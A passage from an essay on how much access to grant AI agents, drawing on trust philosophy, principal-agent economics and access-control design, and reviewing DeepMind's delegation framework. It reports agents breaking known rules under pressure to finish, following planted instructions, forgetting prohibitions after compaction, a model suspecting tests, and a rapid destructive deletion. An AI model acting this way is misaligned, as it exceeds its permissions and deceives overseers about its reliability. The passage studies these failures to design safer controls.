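In *Trust and control* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish influencing control, which aims to prevent violations or mistakes, from safety control, which aims to prevent damage after one has occurred. At PocketOS, the written rules were an attempt at influencing control. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is safety control, and it works whether or not the agent has followed its rules. A scope limit is also closer to safety control, because the agent can still attempt a forbidden call but the service refuses it.

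They add that control can increase or decrease trust. It can increase trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. With software, a gain in effectiveness is more plausible than a gain in willingness. For example, Claude Code's automated reviewer gives an agent reasons when it blocks a command. Control can also make agents less effective, as the information-flow checks did when they stopped agents from finishing legitimate banking tasks.

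### When to widen access

The theories of trust recommend different evidence to a principal who is thinking of giving an agent more access:

| Account | Reason to widen access | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | The people in charge of the agent show good will, and the agent keeps to the limits of what she entrusted | The agent takes on more than she asked, even helpfully |
| Hardin | The supplier loses if she does | The supplier earns more from someone with opposing interests |
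| Hawley | A person or company has undertaken to meet a definite standard | The terms disclaim responsibility |
| Simion and Kelp | The agent has a record of doing this job properly | The job is new, or the designer's purpose differs from hers |
| Nguyen | Thorough testing has made constant checking unnecessary | The agent or its surroundings have changed since the tests |

None of these is enough alone. A well-meaning supplier can build an agent that follows planted instructions, and a firm commitment to pay compensation doesn't make a leaked medical record private again. A good record comes closest to what a principal needs, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If each job is an independent trial and future jobs resemble past ones, about 30 jobs without a failure make a failure rate above 10% unlikely, and about 3,000 make a rate above 0.1% unlikely. The principal in the purchasing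 example caps her loss at £90, so she needs only a hundredth of the evidence she would need without the cap.

Baier observes that trust can grow through small changes in the scope of someone's discretion, and a principal can widen an agent's access the same way. The report assistant might first be allowed to draft messages, then to send them to Alice, and later to write to a list of approved contacts. Success at one stage supports only a modest step to the next, since a hundred good emails are hardly any evidence of how the assistant would handle payments.

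*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for trusting what AI agents report, including demonstrated competence and claims that others can test. The paper is about knowledge, but the second standard also applies to access. An agent's statement that it sent the report to Alice shouldn't count towards its record unless someone can check it against a log that the agent didn't write.

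Baier's moral test for trust is whether a relationship would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. A husband who relies on his wife's fear or ignorance fails the test, because learning of it would give her reason to resist. Baier meant the test for relationships between people, but it also exposes a weakness in evidence about AI agents. If an agent behaves well in a test only because it thinks the work is real, or behaves well at work only because it suspects a test, then confidence in it depends on its ignorance. This is a practical concern because Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions in testing. A scope limit doesn't have this weakness, because the service will refuse anything the agent's token doesn't allow, even if the agent knows exactly what the limit is.

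### The hazard of not questioning

Nguyen thinks that limited beings often have to stop checking in order to get anything done, and a principal who examined every step of an agent's work might as well do the job herself. But trust in his sense also lets something outside a person directly shape what she does. A wrong calendar can make her miss a meeting, but an agent has her credentials and may already have acted in her name by the time she notices a mistake.

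Ropes are also easier to stop thinking about than agents. A sentence in an email can change how an agent behaves, and its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. An agent can also fail on a request that looks just like the last hundred. Discretion makes such failures harder to notice. Baier points out that someone with discretionary powers can pass off a bad result as an honest use of them. An AI agent's failure can be missed in the same way even if the agent has no intention to deceive, because its principal may assume that it had a good reason.

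Approval prompts don't keep a person questioning what an agent does if approval fatigue sets in and the person starts approving without reading. Viehoff mentions cases, described by Gordon, in which someone seems to trust another person while still monitoring him. Those cases are a problem for Nguyen's theory, but the same arrangement is sensible for agent access. The principal lets the agent work, and somebody checks the results.

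A principal can more safely stop thinking about the controls around an agent, such as a spending limit or a delay on deletions, than about the agent itself, because each control does one thing and someone can test whether it still works. But the controls also need inspecting, as the PocketOS token showed.

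## How does delegating to an agent differ from delegating to a person?

Economists have a theory of delegation that hardly mentions trust. It assumes that whoever does the work has interests of his own, and it deals with how a principal can get good work from him anyway. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the classic account. A principal engages an agent to do something for her and lets him make some of the decisions. If both look after themselves, he won't always do what is best for her. She can reward good work, and she can spend money on monitoring, a term that for Jensen and Meckling also covers budget limits and operating rules. The agent may spend something himself on guaranteeing his good behaviour, which they call bonding. Some loss usually remains, so

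agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss.

By this definition, most of what companies do to control an AI agent, from setting scopes to keeping logs, is monitoring. Another pound spent on monitoring makes sense only if it reduces the remaining loss by more than a pound.

The principal's main difficulty is that she lacks information about the person she hires. Before hiring him, she may not know how able he is (hidden information), and once he has started, she may not see what he does (hidden action). She can't remove this difficulty by writing a better contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that a complete contract would have to specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. People can't foresee every circumstance, drafting costs money, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Even a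 simple order for peas to be delivered next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a person hired to carry boxes across a room. Neither the robot's reward nor the person's contract mentions vases. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, while the person walks round it. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract, since she might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. That robot was much simpler than today's agents, which have learned from a vast amount of text about how people behave and would probably avoid the vase. Experiments are needed to show whether they fill such gaps reliably.

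### Pay, dismissal, reputation and liability

The usual remedies for a human agent's misconduct work because people want to keep their money, jobs and reputations. An AI agent owns nothing, so liability cannot affect it directly, and Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money." A developer could build an agent that did, but it would then have a reason to put its own finances before its user's, which is the kind of conflict agency law exists to control. Dismissing an AI agent prevents its next mistake, but the threat of dismissal does not deter the first one, and copies of the same model keep working elsewhere. Reputation systems in online marketplaces assume human sellers, and *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns that a language model sensitive to its prompt may not respond to penalties as the theory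 predicts.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that agents already change their behaviour when the expected payoffs change, and that fining an agent or seizing its assets will influence it if the penalty affects its goals and it learns of it. This is plausible while the agent is working on a task. A shopping agent that knows a shop bans customers for placing false orders has a reason not to place one, because a ban would stop it from finishing its task. A penalty that comes after the task ends gives the agent much less reason to avoid false orders, unless it has a goal that outlasts the task.

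Incentives still affect the companies that supply agents, though sometimes against the customer's interests. Many suppliers charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. According to *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), this creates a moral hazard, because the customer pays for computation and can't see whether it was useful. The paper analyses contracts that tie payment to the result, and finds that changing the terms can change which model is most profitable to use.

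Kolt adds that incentives often don't address the main reason AI agents cause harm. Human agents cause harm largely through disloyalty, whereas an AI agent more often lacks the competence for an unfamiliar task. Offering it a bonus doesn't provide knowledge it lacks, such as the company's refund policy.

Screening, which means spending effort to learn about an agent before relying on it, works better on AI agents than on people. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. A company can give a model a thousand trial tasks, which no job applicant would accept, and apply the results to every copy it runs, as long as the model and its surroundings stay the same.

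### What access rules assume about staff

Companies often give a new employee a copy of a colleague's permissions because it takes less work than choosing each permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* explains that this has been tolerable because the designers of access systems expected common sense and fear of consequences to restrain people.

| What a company expects of employees | Practice that depends on it |
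|---|---|
| They hesitate before breaking a rule | Broad access, with the limits in a handbook |
| They know the unwritten rules | Short instructions |
| They remember a warning | Telling someone once |
| They act slowly | Looking through the logs every week |
| They fail separately | A second person's signature |
| They don't obey text they happen to read | Letting staff open mail from strangers |

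Some agents are more willing than others to break a rule to finish a task. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. In one, the finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The user has left and nobody can approve an exception, so a careful agent does what it can, stops and reports back. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. That rose to 43.6% when the software running them also told them to finish and sent up to six reminders if they stopped early. With the same instruction and reminders, they broke the rule in only 8.5% of runs if the user had stated it herself.

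The agents had almost always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule's text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these violations, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. Violation rates under pressure ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so a company can't assume it knows whether its agent will stop. Lee and colleagues didn't test people or the leading closed models.

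Economists would recognise the effect of pressing an agent to finish its task. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers neglect whatever the tests leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that it can be better to reward the measurable part of a job less strongly. Telling an agent never to leave a task unfinished instead puts more weight on finishing, which is the measurable part of its job.

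Agents' knowledge of unwritten rules is also uneven. A manager might ask an agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without saying that the reason should stay off the company-wide calendar. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 110 requests of this kind, five times each, and counted an attempt as safe if the agent either finished without causing harm or stopped to ask. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. The tasks were based on cases chosen because an earlier model had failed them, so failures should be less common in ordinary work.

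DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once in 51.8% of the same tasks, so it often got a task right on one attempt and wrong on another. By contrast, an employee who knows today that a colleague's resignation is confidential will normally still know it tomorrow. When the request itself broke no rule, Astra was safe on every attempt in 96.4% of file tasks but only 65.6% of communication tasks. The report assistant is doing a communication task when it writes to Alice.

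An agent can lose a warning within one session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the host often replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested compaction with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a prompt that asked it to keep the safety rules. The model kept 53% of them after one summary and 10% after five. In tests described in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed a boundary when the summary preserved it, but did so 87% of the time when the summary left it out.

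An agent may stop following a prohibition even when the session hasn't been summarized. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) finds that over a long session, agents become less likely to follow instructions such as "never forward this" but continue to follow instructions to do something. So an agent might keep writing its log as instructed after it has stopped obeying a ban, and an auditor would see nothing unusual. Restating the prohibition every few turns restored compliance. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that storing users' constraints separately from the summary preserved most of them. Developers can therefore largely fix this forgetting, and a limit enforced by the mail service doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

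Agents can act faster than people. A clerk who deletes the wrong files one at a time gives a colleague a chance to notice, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Yan points out that once an agent is running, a person may step in too late. A company can easily slow an agent down by capping its hourly messages or delaying its deletions, but it also has to review the agent's work sooner. At 20 messages an hour, an agent working day and night can send 3,360 before a weekly check.

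The practice of requiring a second signature assumes that two people seldom make the same mistake. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a bad payment with probability *p*, and that their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each reviewer misses 10% of bad payments and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. With that correlation, both reviewers would miss about 7%. Reviewing payments isn't forecasting, so the real figure could be quite different, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also concludes that two agents checking each other give weaker assurance than two people.

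Using models from different suppliers only partly reduces the risk that they make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which a majority vote among programs written by five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also cites an older experiment in which human programmers working separately made many of the same mistakes, so people's errors aren't fully independent either.

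Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may agree simply because the same questions are hard for all of them, and that how alike they seem depends on the comparison a researcher chooses. This objection matters for explaining the errors, but it does little to help a company that wanted a second opinion on the hard cases.

The newest models differ widely in how often they follow instructions planted in text they read. In the July tests of prompt injection, some followed almost none and another followed nearly one in five. People fall for fraudulent emails too, but few employees would forward confidential records because they read an instruction to do so in one of them. An agent can also give too little weight to legitimate instructions it finds while working, such as the company's payment procedure. In Unfinished-Bench, agents were much more willing to break a rule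 they had found than one the user had given them. A good employee gives the procedure manual more weight than a stranger's note. Training an agent to discount whatever it reads might make it ignore both, though Lee and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

### Where agents are easier to manage

A manager can't reasonably rewrite an employee's permissions before every task, but software can do this for an agent with little overhead, as the experiments with task-based limits showed. It can also end the access when the task is over, and nobody has to explain either change to the agent.

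A host can record every call an agent makes and everything it reads. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that nobody can monitor a human worker that completely. Although the record is easy to make, people may find it hard to understand. Kolt cites the objection that it makes little sense to rely on people to monitor a system meant to outperform them.

Close supervision can also harm people in ways it doesn't seem to harm agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking management by algorithm to stress and worse jobs, and they want AI systems to assign work without making people feel micromanaged. An agent isn't known to resent close supervision, so a company can choose the agent's permissions based only on safety and usefulness.

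### Employee, lower-trust identity or tool?

Some people would treat an agent as a new employee. One worker interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) suggested a code of conduct for agents like the one for staff, with additions for each team. Infosecurity Magazine proposes keeping records of agents' abilities and limits, like personnel files. This approach is practical because companies already know how to assign a supervisor, review someone's access and close an account when that person leaves. But a code of conduct protects a company only if those it covers follow it under pressure, and Unfinished-Bench suggests that many agents would read the code, copy it into their notes and break it anyway. Other workers interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* doubted that human etiquette fully applied to agents.

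Michael Scott, Immuta's head of security, wants companies to treat an agent as a lower-trust identity that doesn't automatically get all of its user's access. He told Help Net Security that agents find ways of doing a job that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. He also thinks agents accumulate excess access differently from staff. Employees typically do so by keeping old permissions after changing jobs, while one agent may work for several people with different permissions and create further agents to help.

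Scott's position amounts to checking three limits on every request:

agent's access = user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's grant

If an agent's access is limited both by its user's permissions and by a separate ceiling, an agent working for a junior employee can't use a director's access, and one working for a director doesn't get all of hers. But a ceiling set too low stops people from delegating work they are entitled to do. They may respond by giving the agent their own passwords, which removes the ceiling altogether.

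The remaining view is that an agent is a tool and its user the only actor. Kolt cites an earlier comparison of software agents to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine", and the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's Assistant. This keeps responsibility with someone who can bear it. But if services applied this view to access, the agent would get everything the user has, and services would have no reason to record which of them acted. Unlike a typewriter, an agent can also decide whom to write to. Blaming the user for whatever happens can be unfair when she had little control. Tomašev and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

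The lower-trust identity is the best of these approaches for deciding access, because it doesn't rely on the agent hesitating, remembering or knowing what everyone in the office knows. A company that adopts it can still name a supervisor for the agent and close old accounts, as a personnel department does for employees. Responsibility can stay with a person or company.

### What Google DeepMind proposes

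*Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes an untested framework for handling access and responsibility together. The paper treats delegation as transferring authority and making someone accountable for the result, as well as dividing up a task. The framework covers both people and AI systems, whether they are delegating tasks or taking them on.

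Tomašev and colleagues would let agents hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, an agent would get permission only when it needed it and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They combine the usual narrowing of permissions at each handoff with "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. An agent can be competent to use a database without being a good judge of who else should use it, so it may have to ask an outside verifier before granting access. If an agent's record suddenly worsens, the system should cancel its tokens all along the delegation chain.

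Each agent in a chain of delegation is responsible to whoever delegated to it. If A delegates to B and B to C, A holds B responsible for everything, including C's mistakes, and B has to recover any loss from C. B also signs a report on C's work, so A can check B's supervision without supervising C. In a long chain, the original user could have to deal with a failure many steps away. The framework therefore includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority.

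Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. A doubtful request can pass down a long chain of agents if each one checks only for obvious violations. The researchers want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. They would also delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and would split up tasks until that is possible.

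### The report for Alice under this scheme

Suppose the employee's assistant uses a reviewing agent supplied by another company, and the reviewer wants help from a translation agent.

1. The assistant drafts the report under a standing permission, because a draft is easy to discard.
2. It shares the draft with the reviewing agent. A meta-permission allows it to share the draft but not the records.
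3. The reviewer asks to send the draft to the translation agent, which the employee hadn't foreseen. At this firebreak, the reviewer's supplier accepts liability for the translator, or the work stops until the employee decides.
4. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email among the actions that nobody can undo. The assistant therefore receives permission to send only now, for this version and for Alice, and the employee has to confirm it.

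If a record contains the sentence about Bob, the assistant may still try to write to him, but its permission for this task doesn't cover him. Limiting permission to the task is safer than giving the assistant standing permission to write to both contacts. The signed reports would also show which agent handled which version.

The scheme works less well for the contents of the report. Software can verify that version 3 went to Alice, but verifying that the summary represents the records fairly is much harder, and splitting the task into smaller pieces doesn't obviously help. As with CaMeL, a planted sentence could still distort the summary.

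Liability is also harder to assign than it appears from the chain of A, B and C. Only a person or company can accept it, so the firebreak at step 3 requires a contract with the reviewer's supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit money before starting, which is bonding in Jensen and Meckling's sense. But the deposit deters only whoever owns the money. If the employee's company runs all three agents, B's claim against C is a claim by the company against itself, though the signed reports would still help the company find the fault.

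Many agents in Unfinished-Bench failed to stop at a firebreak once they had been told to finish, so the host or the mail service has to enforce the stop. Each stop also produces another approval prompt. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that frequent prompts can wear people out, so they would interrupt the employee only when the stakes or the uncertainty is high.

An employee who reads every prompt may still gradually lose the ability to judge the agent's work. If she hasn't opened the records for a year, she may not notice that a report leaves out an unfavorable figure. Handing the report to a junior colleague would carry the same risk for her, but somebody in the office would still know the records. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, to keep up their skills. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency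 in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, makes preserving such skills a condition of legitimate delegation, alongside authorization, a limited scope, oversight that the user can understand and a real chance to contest the result.
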